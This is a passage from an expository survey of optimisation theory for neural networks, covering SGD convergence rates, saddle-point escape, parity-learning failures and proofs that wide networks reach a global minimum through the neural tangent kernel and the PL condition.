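The 20-layer chain shows why these remedies can improve both convergence and speed. With η = 0.05, training diverges if the weights start at 2 and takes 291,000 steps if they start at 0.5. Starting the weights close to 1 prevents the divergence in the first case and speeds up training in the second.

Step size also links convergence and convergence speed in practice. As on the quadratic with curvatures 1 and 100, a few very steep directions require small steps, which slow progress in all the others. If batch normalisation removes the steepest directions, it prevents divergence at a given step size, so the practitioner can take larger steps and train faster.

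*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares the training loss of simplified plain and residual networks, ten of each type trained from random starting weights, after a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the loss of the plain networks from 0.13 to 0.46, a factor of about 3.5, and that of the residual networks from 0.055 to 0.083, a factor of about 1.5. But the 44-layer plain network started with a learning rate of 0.001, because larger ones did not work, while the other networks started with 0.01. Some of its extra loss may come from the lower learning rate, and a comparison at a fixed number of epochs cannot show how much of the gap would have closed with longer training.

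## Saddle points and the cost of reaching a stationary point, 2013 to 2019

Classical optimisation theory gives a maximum number of steps that gradient descent needs to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. Between 2013 and 2019, theorists extended this guarantee to SGD and proved that no algorithm can improve on it without further assumptions. Over the same period, many researchers began to attribute slow training to saddle points rather than local minima.

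### The descent lemma

If F has smoothness constant L, the loss after a step s is at most what the slope predicts plus a curvature term:

F(θ + s) ≤ F(θ) + ∇F(θ)·s + (L/2)‖s‖².

Gradient descent with η = 1/L takes the step s = −∇F(θ)/L. The slope term is then −‖∇F(θ)‖²/L, and the curvature term is half that size with the opposite sign, so

F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − ‖∇F(θₜ)‖²/(2L).

This is the descent lemma. The loss starts at F₀ and can fall by at most F₀ − F*, so the squared gradient norms over T steps add up to at most 2L(F₀ − F*). The smallest is therefore at most 2L(F₀ − F*)/T.

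Suppose L = 100, F₀ − F* = 10 and the target gradient norm is 0.01. As long as the gradient norm is above 0.01, every step lowers the loss by at least 0.0001/200, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. The loss can fall by at most 10, so gradient descent meets the target within 20 million steps. Halving the target norm quadruples this limit.

The bound is often very loose. For the quadratic ½(x² + 100y²) started at x = y = 1, the bound is 101 million steps for the same target, but gradient descent with η = 0.01 reaches it in about 458. The bound also assumes that a constant L holds along the whole path and that steps are small relative to the curvature. Measurements from 2021 onwards show that real training breaks the second assumption.

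The guarantee bounds only speed, not the loss that the run reaches. The two-valley function f has zero gradient at w = 0.960, so a run that starts there meets any gradient target at once, with an excess loss of 0.60. The problem can remain even when the only stationary point is the global minimum, as with the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function discussed in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017). Methods that pick each step size by searching along a line need exponentially many steps to bring this function's loss close to the minimum, because in some places the gradient is tiny while the loss is still well above the minimum. Under the PL condition, a small gradient implies a small excess loss, but the descent lemma does not assume that condition.

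### The price of noisy gradients

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, carried the argument over to SGD. They assumed that the random gradient is right on average and that its mean squared distance from the true gradient is at most σ². The noise adds up to Lη²σ²/2 to the expected loss at each step. For η ≤ 1/L, summing over T steps gives

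average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ 2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + Lησ².

A large η makes the first term small and the second large. The best step size is proportional to 1/√T, and for large T it makes the right-hand side 2σ√(2L(F₀ − F*)/T).

With σ = 1 and the other numbers as before, bringing this down to 0.0001 takes about 800 billion steps, each with η = 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is 40,000 times as many steps as with exact gradients, and each step is 20,000 times smaller. In general the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁴ for a target gradient norm ε, compared with 1/ε² for gradient descent. (Ghadimi and Lan write the SGD rate as 1/ε² because their ε bounds the squared norm.)

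SGD never computes the true gradient, so it is also hard to tell when it has reached a near-stationary point. Ghadimi and Lan's method returns the weights from a randomly chosen step, and their theorem bounds the expected squared gradient norm at those weights. With a constant step size, each step is equally likely to be chosen.

### What an optimal rate is

On L-smooth functions, gradient descent is optimal up to a constant factor among procedures that repeatedly choose a point, query the loss and all of its derivatives there, and use the answers to choose the next point. Carmon and colleagues proved that for every such procedure, including randomised ones, there is an L-smooth function on which it needs at least a constant times L(F₀ − F*)/ε² queries. Gradient descent needs at most 2L(F₀ − F*)/ε².

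The hard function's coordinates form a chain and all start at zero. Each query reveals at most one further coordinate, and the gradient norm stays above ε until the procedure has moved a number of coordinates proportional to L(F₀ − F*)/ε². *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the same chain. The noisy gradient reveals the next coordinate only with probability proportional to ε²/σ², so each coordinate takes about σ²/ε² attempts. The two counts multiply, and the total grows like 1/ε⁴, which matches Ghadimi and Lan's rate for SGD. On convex functions the counts add, and the total grows only like 1/ε².

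If the Hessian also changes at a bounded rate, some methods that use only gradients need fewer steps, about 1/ε^(7/4). *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no deterministic method of this kind can beat 1/ε^(12/7). The last column below omits constants and logarithms, so it is useful only for comparing growth rates.

| Available information | Extra assumption | Growth in steps | Method that attains it | At ε = 0.01 |
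|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | None | 1/ε² | Gradient descent | 10,000 |
| Exact gradients | Hessian changes at a bounded rate | Between 1/ε^(12/7) and 1/ε^(7/4) | Accelerated methods (upper figure) | 2,700 to 3,200 |
| Gradients and Hessians | Hessian changes at a bounded rate | 1/ε^(3/2) | Cubic-regularised Newton | 1,000 |
| Noisy gradients | None | 1/ε⁴ | SGD | 100 million |
| Noisy gradients, two points per random draw | Noisy gradients also change smoothly | 1/ε³ | Variance reduction | 1 million |

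Newton-type methods take fewer steps, but each step takes more computation because the Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries. Variance reduction evaluates the same random example at two nearby points and uses the difference to cancel noise. Arjevani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on 1/ε⁴ without the smoothness assumption in the last row.

"Optimal" means that no algorithm has a better worst case over the class of functions. A different method can still be far faster than SGD on a particular network. The class includes functions with more dimensions than queries, and Carmon and colleagues' construction uses 2T + 1 dimensions to force T steps from deterministic algorithms. In two dimensions, a grid search needs only about 1/ε evaluations. Networks have enough weights for the high-dimensional case, but nobody obtained the hard chains by training a network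 on data.

Theorists settled for stationary points because finding a global minimum is also intractable in the worst case. Carmon and colleagues cite a result by Nemirovski and Yudin that getting within ε of the minimum value of a general smooth function can take about (1/ε)^d queries in d dimensions. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰⁰ queries.

### From local minima to saddle points

If gradient descent is only guaranteed to find a stationary point, it matters which kind is common. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that in large networks almost all stationary points with high loss are saddle points.

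Their argument starts from random functions. Suppose that at a stationary point of a random function of N variables, each of the N curvatures is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the signs were independent, all of them would be positive with probability 2^(−N), which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in 10³⁰ for N = 100. The curvatures of a random matrix are dependent and tend to spread apart, which makes it even less likely that all of them are positive.

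The physicists Alan Bray and David Dean had shown in 2007 that if the loss is a random Gaussian function, the curvatures at a stationary point follow a semicircular distribution whose centre decreases as the loss rises. A stationary point with high loss therefore has many negative curvatures and is a saddle. The whole semicircle lies above zero only near the lowest loss, so nearly all local minima have a loss close to the global minimum. At intermediate losses, many curvatures are near zero, which produces plateaus around the saddles.

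The argument is about random functions, and it can fail for a network loss because the loss has structure. It fails for Auer and colleagues' single neuron, which has billions of local minima. Dauphin and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on small networks, using MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They searched for stationary points with Newton's method, starting near weights that training had visited and, for MNIST, also near random weights. The fraction of negative curvatures at these points rose steadily with the loss, as the theory predicts. But the distribution of curvatures was not a semicircle, and it had a large peak at zero.

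Newton's method is attracted to saddles because it divides the gradient along each principal direction by the curvature, and a negative curvature reverses the step. Consider ½(x² − 0.01y²), starting at x = 1 and y = 0.1. Newton's method reaches the saddle at the origin in one step. Gradient descent with η = 1 multiplies y by 1.01 at each step, so y needs 232 steps to reach 1. Dauphin and colleagues proposed saddle-free Newton, which divides by the absolute value of the curvature. With this method, y doubles at each step and passes 1 after four steps.

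On the smallest networks, SGD, damped Newton and the saddle-free method reached similar training errors, but as the networks grew, the saddle-free method reached much lower errors than the other two. The researchers also trained a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, with seven hidden layers. SGD stalled at a squared error of 1.0. Saddle-free Newton, started from that point, reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. Switching to saddle-free Newton after SGD stalled also improved a small recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time.

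These results show that SGD had stopped far from the best reachable loss. They are weaker evidence that saddles had stopped it, because dividing by the absolute curvature also speeds up progress along shallow directions that curve upwards. The text experiment partly controlled for this by running a damped truncated Newton method, which also corrects for uneven upward curvature, from the same point. That method gave little improvement, but Dauphin and colleagues note that damping can shrink the steps in the shallow directions that matter. The final weights had fewer negative curvatures than the SGD weights. This fits the saddle explanation, but it would be expected of any method that lowers the loss, given the measured relation between loss and negative curvature.

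### Loss along a straight line

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, reached a different conclusion. They plotted the training loss along the straight line between a network's starting weights θᵢ and its final weights θ_f, at points (1 − α)θᵢ + αθ_f for α between 0 and 1. If SGD had got past a series of hills in the loss, some might appear on this line.

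"Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems" (2014) found almost no obstacles on the straight line from the starting weights to the trained weights in seven models that performed well on standard tasks, including fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The loss usually fell smoothly along the line, with a flat stretch near the start, and measuring it at more closely spaced points revealed no small bumps. A convolutional network had a low barrier close to its starting weights. A generative model called an MP-DBM had a second minimum with high loss on the line, but SGD had passed well to one side of it.

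The two-neuron loss (vw − 1)² shows the usual pattern. Along the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), it falls continuously from 0.98 to 0, slowly at first near the saddle at the origin, then faster, then slowly again near the minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize", and that poor conditioning and gradient noise are more likely than saddles or local minima to slow training.

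If the loss decreases smoothly along the line from the starting weights to the trained weights θ_f, then a descending route between them exists. But a researcher can draw this line only after training has found θ_f, and it doesn't show how long training takes. In the 20-layer chain from the previous section, if all weights start at 0.5, gradient descent follows the line to the solution exactly. The loss never rises along the way, but training takes about 291,000 steps with η = 0.05.

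A barrier on the line is equally hard to interpret. The points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both solve the two-neuron problem, and the curve vw = 1 joins them at zero loss, but the loss halfway along the straight line between them is 12.4. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point with a similar linear model. They also warn about selection, since their networks had performed well, possibly because researchers had already discarded settings that SGD could not handle.

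SGD did not follow the straight line, so Goodfellow and colleagues also examined the loss between the line and the actual path. They found no obstacles there for most models, but for a network trained on deliberately altered images, a small, steep wall in the loss confined SGD to a narrow canyon. They saw negative curvature early in most runs and no sign that SGD had trouble leaving the saddle near the origin. They also showed that a random walk in a high-dimensional space, plotted by its distance from such a line, gives nearly the same smooth arc as training, so one can infer little about training from the arc's shape.

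Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, used similar plots to argue the opposite. They trained image networks with several optimisers, using the same initial weights and mini-batches for each. The final weights had similar accuracy, but ridges of high loss lay on the lines between them. Switching optimisers late in training, when accuracy had almost stopped rising, also led to a different final point. Im and colleagues inferred that the optimisers were leaving saddles by different routes even at that stage.

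The inference is doubtful. The two-neuron example shows that two points can have a ridge on the straight line between them and still be joined by a level valley. Im and colleagues also found that each optimiser tended towards a characteristic weight size, and that after a switch the weights quickly moved to the new optimiser's typical size. That would make the optimisers finish at different points with or without saddles. Both sets of plots come from networks of 2014 to 2016 and cannot settle how much time training spends near saddles in much larger models.

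### How long escape takes

The function ½(x² − y²) has a strict saddle at the origin. With η = 0.1, gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1 at each step. If y starts at a small offset y₀, it reaches 1 after about ln(1/y₀)/ln 1.1 steps:

| Initial offset y₀ | Steps until y reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 145 |
| 10⁻¹² | 290 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2,416 |
| 0 | never |

Starting ten times closer to the line y = 0 adds about 24 steps. The run gets stuck permanently only if it starts exactly on that line, and a random start has zero probability of landing there.

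Jason Lee, Max Simchowitz, Michael Jordan and Benjamin Recht generalised this in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*. They proved that if F is twice continuously differentiable with smoothness constant L, and η < 1/L, then gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. Near the saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, which therefore has zero volume. A run that starts further away must eventually land on that surface to converge to the saddle. With η < 1/L, each step is a smooth, reversible map, so stepping backwards from a set of zero volume gives a set of zero volume.

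*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) loosens two of the conditions, with a version of the theorem for saddles that form connected sets and for functions without a global smoothness constant. The saddles must still be strict. On the one-weight loss (w⁷ − 1)², for example, runs with small steps that start between −1 and 0 converge to w = 0, where the curvature is zero. Deep linear networks also have saddles that are not strict, so the theorem alone does not prove that they train successfully. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) addresses this by classifying the stationary points by the rank of the product of the weight matrices. Every stationary point that is not a global minimum among products of its own rank is a strict saddle, so gradient descent from almost every starting point converges to a global minimum among products of some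 rank.

The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) notes that "almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence." Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) proved how slow it can be in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. They constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent, started at random in a cube, passes close to d saddles before it reaches a minimum. At each saddle, one coordinate grows until the run escapes, while the coordinates that have yet to escape shrink towards zero. The run therefore passes closer to each saddle than to the one before, and takes longer to escape.

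Suppose the growing coordinate is multiplied by 1.5 at each step and the waiting ones by ½, which are the rates for x² − y² with η = ¼. A coordinate that has waited for t steps then needs about 1.7t steps to recover. If the first escape takes 10 steps, the tenth escape takes about 50,000 steps and the twentieth about a billion. The function in the proof has no unusual features, but it was built specifically to have a series of saddles. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) later gave a two-dimensional example.

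Adding small random perturbations removes the exponential delay. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed perturbed gradient descent, which is gradient descent that adds a small random vector to the weights whenever the gradient is small and it has not recently done so. On ½(x² − y²), a run that sits exactly at the saddle leaves it within 73 steps after a perturbation of 0.001 in y. On Du and colleagues' staircase, the perturbation restores the lost offset at every saddle, so all the escapes take about the same time.

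The number of steps needed to escape the saddle grows only slowly with the number of weights. A random vector of length r in d dimensions usually has a component of about r/√d along any one direction. If only one direction leads down and the network has a million weights, the kick's component along that direction is about a thousand times smaller than the kick. On the quadratic, this adds 72 or 73 steps.

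Perturbed gradient descent finds an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient norm is at most ε and no curvature is below −√(ρε). Here ρ bounds how fast the Hessian can change. Jin and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps grows like 1/ε², the same rate as for reaching any stationary point. The bound that Du and colleagues quote includes the fourth power of a logarithm. This factor is about a million for a million weights, a 10 per cent chance of failure, and the earlier values of L, loss and ε. The bound is an upper limit, and the quadratic suggests that the real delay is much smaller.

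*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved a rate of 1/ε⁴ for SGD, up to logarithmic factors, the same as for ordinary stationary points. The proof assumes that the noisy gradients change smoothly with the weights. Without that assumption the bound gains a factor of d, which still improves on earlier bounds that grew at least like d⁴.

Their algorithm adds noise deliberately, because the sampling noise of SGD may be zero at a saddle point. For example, in the network that predicts vwx from x, the gradient on any example is zero at v = w = 0. SGD started there never moves, but it can move after any random change to both weights.

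Escaping strict saddles does not guarantee a low loss either, because the poor minimum of f at w = 0.960 is also a second-order stationary point. The theorems guarantee a global minimum only where every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, as in several matrix and tensor factorisation problems and in Baldi and Hornik's linear networks.

### Plateaus without a nearby saddle

Training can also stall because the gradient carries almost no information about the function to be learned. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) demonstrated this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* by training a network to predict whether a fixed, randomly chosen subset of its d input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to represent any such rule exactly. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew,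 and at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing.

There are 2^d possible subsets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, at a given set of weights, the variance of the gradient across these subsets is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on which subset is correct is therefore typically no more than G/32,768. If the noise from a single example is of size G, averaging it down to that level takes about a billion examples.

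A linear model trained with squared error is an extreme case. The subset affects its gradient only through the correlation between each input bit and the label. That correlation is exactly zero for every subset of two or more bits, so the gradient is the same for all of these subsets.

The bound does not depend on the network's architecture, so extra width or depth does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a stronger result, that a gradient method needs exponentially many steps even if the errors in its gradients are far smaller than a computer's rounding error. Gaussian elimination, by contrast, usually solves the problem easily, with only a few more than d examples, because each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in the unknown subset. The objective here is the average loss over all possible inputs, so a wide network could still memorise a small fixed training set without discovering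 the rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found no sign that local minima or saddles caused the failure, and changing the information in the gradient can fix it. In a second experiment, each input was a set of k small images, each showing a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the slopes' directions. A network trained only on that label learned much more slowly as k grew, and at large enough k it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When the image-reading part was also trained on the direction of each line, the network learned within 2,500 steps.

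## Proofs that wide networks reach a global minimum, and counterexamples, 2018 to 2020

While theorists were still debating saddle points, an experiment suggested that large networks almost routinely reach a global minimum of the training loss. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained several standard networks with SGD. The new labels were unrelated to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising them.

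The image network Inception and a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units both fitted all 50,000 random labels. AlexNet, an older image network, fitted 99.82 per cent, and a network with one hidden layer fitted 99.34 per cent. Each network classified about 10 per cent of new images correctly, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rates they had used for the true labels, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, again without retuning, a larger version of Inception fitted 95.20 per cent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

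These results limit how large the optimisation error can be, because the usual losses cannot go below zero. F* lies between zero and the loss that a run reaches, so a training loss near zero means that the representation error and the optimisation error are both near zero, even though nobody can compute F*. The random-label results also rule out the explanation that training succeeds only because natural images are easy to classify. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that these results were surprising because networks that behaved like a simple class of models should have had a high training error on random labels.

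The one failure was AlexNet, which did not converge on random labels when Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on large weights. The penalty raises the objective's minimum, so this failure alone does not show whether SGD missed a better solution.

It is easy to prove that suitable weights exist. Zhang and colleagues did so with a network of n ReLU neurons that all look at the input along one direction a:

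f(x) = v₁ReLU(a·x − b₁) + … + vₙReLU(a·x − bₙ).

One can choose a so that the n numbers a·xᵢ all differ, and sort the examples by these numbers in increasing order. The threshold b₁ lies below the first number, and each later bⱼ lies between the (j − 1)th and the jth. Neuron j then outputs zero on the first j − 1 examples, so one can set v₁ to fit the first example, then v₂ to fit the second without changing the output on the first, and so on. This takes 2n + d weights for inputs with d numbers, or 103,072 for CIFAR-10. The networks in the experiment had more than 1.2 million weights.

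The recipe does not explain why SGD finds such weights. Blum and Rivest's hardness theorem does not rule out an explanation, because it concerns a network of fixed size. In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent reaches a global minimum if the network is wide enough.

### An equation for the errors

The proofs follow the network's errors instead of its weights. Let rᵢ = f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the error on example i, and let the loss be S = ½(r₁² + … + rₙ²). Using the sum and not the average changes only the time scale. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move according to

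dθ/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f_θ(xⱼ).

By the chain rule, the error on example i changes at the rate ∇f_θ(xᵢ)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation into this gives

dr/dt = −K r, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇f_θ(xᵢ)·∇f_θ(xⱼ).

(Sun prints this equation without the minus sign, which would make the errors grow.) The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training examples. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how much a step that corrects example j also changes the output on example i. K is n × n regardless of how many weights the network has, and its eigenvalues are never negative.

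If the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ > 0 throughout training, then

dS/dt = −rᵀK r ≤ −λ‖r‖² = −2λS,

so S(t) ≤ exp(−2λt) S(0), and the loss falls to zero exponentially fast. For a linear model K never changes, and one need only check λ once. For a neural network K depends on the weights, and nothing in the equation stops λ from shrinking to zero along the way.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that this problem disappears in the limit of infinite width. As the hidden layers of a fully connected network with random starting weights grow one after another, K approaches a fixed matrix that depends only on the data, the depth, the activation function and the variance of the weights. In this limit, K also stays constant over any fixed stretch of training time. If the inputs lie on a unit sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial, all eigenvalues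 of the limiting matrix are positive for a network with at least one hidden layer. The error along each eigenvector then shrinks in proportion to exp(−λᵢt), so the network fits some patterns much sooner than others.

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers no finite network, and it excludes the ReLU because it requires a smooth activation function.

### Why width holds the kernel still

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a version for finite networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. Their network is

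f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x),

where each aᵣ is +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and gradient descent trains only the vectors wᵣ, which start as random Gaussian vectors. In this network Kᵢⱼ is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both examples. K can therefore change only when neurons switch on or off.

The factor 1/√m limits each neuron's speed to at most √(n/m)‖r‖. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above half its infinite-width value λ₀, the errors shrink exponentially, so each neuron travels at most a constant times √n‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m). Making the network a hundred times wider reduces this distance tenfold. A neuron can switch between active and inactive on example i only if wᵣ·xᵢ started closer to zero than the distance the neuron travels. For a distance R, the probability of this is at most about 0.8R, so in a wide network few neurons switch and K barely changes.

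Du and colleagues use a proof by contradiction to avoid assuming the eigenvalue bound they are proving. If the eigenvalue ever fell below λ₀/2, there would be a first moment at which it did. Up to that moment the weights would have moved too little to cause the fall.

The network still learns, although no neuron moves far. Each of the m neurons changes by order 1/√m, and the factor 1/√m in front of the sum reduces its contribution to order 1/m, so the m contributions add up to a change of order 1 in the output.

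The value of λ₀ depends on how similar the inputs are. With two inputs of length 1 at right angles, K is ½ times the identity matrix, and the errors shrink a hundredfold in about 9 units of time. If the angle is 10 degrees, the eigenvalues are 0.965 and 0.035. The smaller one determines how fast the network learns to give the two inputs different outputs, and the error in that difference takes about 132 units to shrink a hundredfold. At 1 degree it takes about 1,600 units. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

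Du and colleagues also tested the argument on 1,000 random inputs with random targets. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and the neuron that moved furthest stayed closer to its initial weights.

### How wide is wide enough

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth, including convolutional and residual ones. They assume a minimum distance between any two training inputs. Much of their work shows that signals and gradients neither vanish nor explode across the layers. With Kaiming initialization, a crude estimate allows growth by a factor of two at each layer, but they bound the total growth by about the square root of the depth. Shamir's exponential slowdown for chains of single neurons therefore does not carry over to very wide layers.

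They then show that the gradients of different examples cannot cancel, because examples that start a distance s apart remain distinguishable at every layer. Near the starting weights, the squared gradient is therefore at least a constant times the loss, so no saddle point or other stationary point there has a positive loss.

Their theorem also shows that SGD converges at an exponential rate. This is consistent with the 1/ε⁴ rate of Ghadimi and Lan, which allows for noise that persists throughout training, because here the noise vanishes at weights that fit every example.

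Allen-Zhu and colleagues stated the required width only as a large polynomial and did not try to reduce it. Zou and Gu (2019) gave the size of that polynomial and reduced it in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of outputs, and D here is the number of hidden layers.

| Theorem | Network | Width grows like | Factor from n alone, n = 1,000 | Steps grow like |
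|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁸ | n²/λ₀² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep ReLU | n²⁴D¹²/s⁸ | 10⁷² | n⁶D²/s² |
| Zou and Gu | Deep ReLU | n⁸D¹²/s⁴ | 10²⁴ | n²D²/s |

The first row looks mildest partly because λ₀ contains some of the dependence on n. Zou and Gu prove that λ₀ is at least a constant times s/n². If λ₀ equals this lower bound, the n⁶ becomes n¹⁴.

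No one can build networks of these widths. The network with three layers of 512 units fitted 50,000 random labels, while the last row gives a width of 10²⁴ for only 1,000 examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical use and attribute most of this to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU. Results for one hidden layer came closer to practice. Sun reports that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved global convergence once the number of weights exceeds the order of n², which is a million weights for 1,000 examples, and that Su and Yang analysed gradient descent with a number of ReLU neurons proportional to n.

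### One inequality for all three questions

The kernel argument is a special case of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, ½‖∇F‖² ≥ μ(F − F*). The linear rate that Bandeira and colleagues prove for it follows from the descent lemma. With η = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F(θₜ)‖²/(2L), which under the PL condition is at least (μ/L)(F(θₜ) − F*). Therefore

F(θₜ₊₁) − F* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(F(θₜ) − F*),

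and after t steps the excess loss is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵗ times its starting value.

For the squared loss S, the gradient is Σᵢ rᵢ∇f_θ(xᵢ), and its squared length is rᵀK r. Wherever all eigenvalues of K are at least λ, this squared length is at least 2λS, so the loss satisfies the PL condition with μ = λ and a minimum of zero.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, made this the basis of a general theory. They argue that convexity cannot explain why training works, even close to a solution. For example, the two-neuron loss (vw − 1)² has a curve of global minima at vw = 1. The points (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) both lie on this curve, but the loss halfway between them is about 0.00008, whereas a convex loss would be zero there too. The midpoint lies off the curve however close together the two points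 are.

*Fit without fear* (2021) points out that the PL condition, unlike convexity, allows the minima to form a curved set. In the two-neuron example, ½‖∇F‖² = 2(v² + w²)F, so the condition holds with a constant μ in any region bounded away from the saddle at the origin.

Liu and colleagues use a local version of the PL condition, PL*, which replaces F − F* by F and needs to hold only in part of the weight space. They show that wide networks satisfy it in most of the space but not everywhere. Under PL*, √F falls by at least √(μ/2) for every unit of distance that gradient flow travels, so the path is no longer than √(2F₀/μ), where F₀ is the starting loss. If the condition holds in a ball of that radius around the starting weights, gradient flow stays inside the ball and converges to zero loss.

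On the two-neuron loss, gradient descent from v = 2, w = 0.4 starts at F₀ = 0.04. In the ball of radius 0.11 around this point, μ is at least 7.4, so the path is at most 0.104 long and stays inside the ball. No ball around (0.1, 0.1), which is near the saddle, satisfies the condition. Gradient descent with small steps still reaches a global minimum from there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

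Where the proof does apply, it shows that the path has finite length, so the weights converge to a single point. It also shows that the loss falls to the global minimum at a known exponential rate. In the notation of the first section, F∞ = F* and only speed error remains, which shrinks at every step.

The logarithmic loss used for classification has no minimum, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove the weaker result that gradient descent classifies every training example correctly within a polynomial number of steps.

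### Lazy training

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes what the wide-network proofs have in common. The weights hardly move, so the model behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights. The paper calls this lazy training and shows that it is not specific to neural networks. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large constant produces the same effect, provided the output starts near zero.

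A model with a single weight shows how a large output multiplier makes the problem almost linear without making the model any better. Its output is α(w² − 1), its target is 1, and training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0. The kernel has one entry, (2αw)². With α = 1, the weight has to reach √2 to fit the target, and the kernel doubles from 4 to 8. With α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the kernel changes by 1 per cent. The factor 1/√m has the same role in the wide-network theorems.

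The objection is that real networks do not train this way. Sun reports that their weights move a reasonable distance, probably out of the region where the linear approximation holds, and that SGD on practical networks behaves differently from lazy training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that practical training often leaves the region their theorem covers. They also plotted the loss around the training path of a 19-layer image network on CIFAR-10. At every stage they plotted, following the gradient still lowered the loss sufficiently, without any need to search for a direction of negative curvature. The favourable geometry may therefore extend beyond the region the theorem covers, but the proof does not explain why.

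A second line of theory divides the output by m instead of √m. Each neuron must then move a substantial distance, and a partial differential equation describes how the population of neurons evolves. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach used this approach in 2018 to study convergence to a global minimum. According to Du and colleagues, Chizat and Bach's analysis needs infinitely many neurons, and its treatment of the ReLU is formal rather than rigorous. The theory allows the network's features to change, but it lacks the finite-width guarantees and explicit convergence rates of the lazy proofs.

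Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, made no assumptions about width. They trained three kinds of network to near-zero loss and took the final weights θ* as a global minimum. They checked whether the gradient steps, summed over each epoch, pointed towards θ* at least as strongly as convexity would require. This held for the whole run on MNIST and after the first few epochs on CIFAR-10. They proved that if it holds throughout, and the learning rate is small enough, no epoch leaves the weights further from θ* than they started. A stricter version of the condition, which must hold at every step, guarantees that the weights converge to a global minimum.

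This is more useful for describing a successful run than for predicting one, because θ* is known only after training has succeeded. The steady approach to θ* is weak evidence by itself, since in many dimensions a random walk also gets steadily closer to the point where it stops. The test on the gradients is more informative, because there is no reason to expect a random walk to pass it.

### Theorems about the surface

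Other theorists studied the shape of the loss surface without analyzing any training algorithm. Their results hold for much narrower networks, but they do not guarantee that gradient descent converges.

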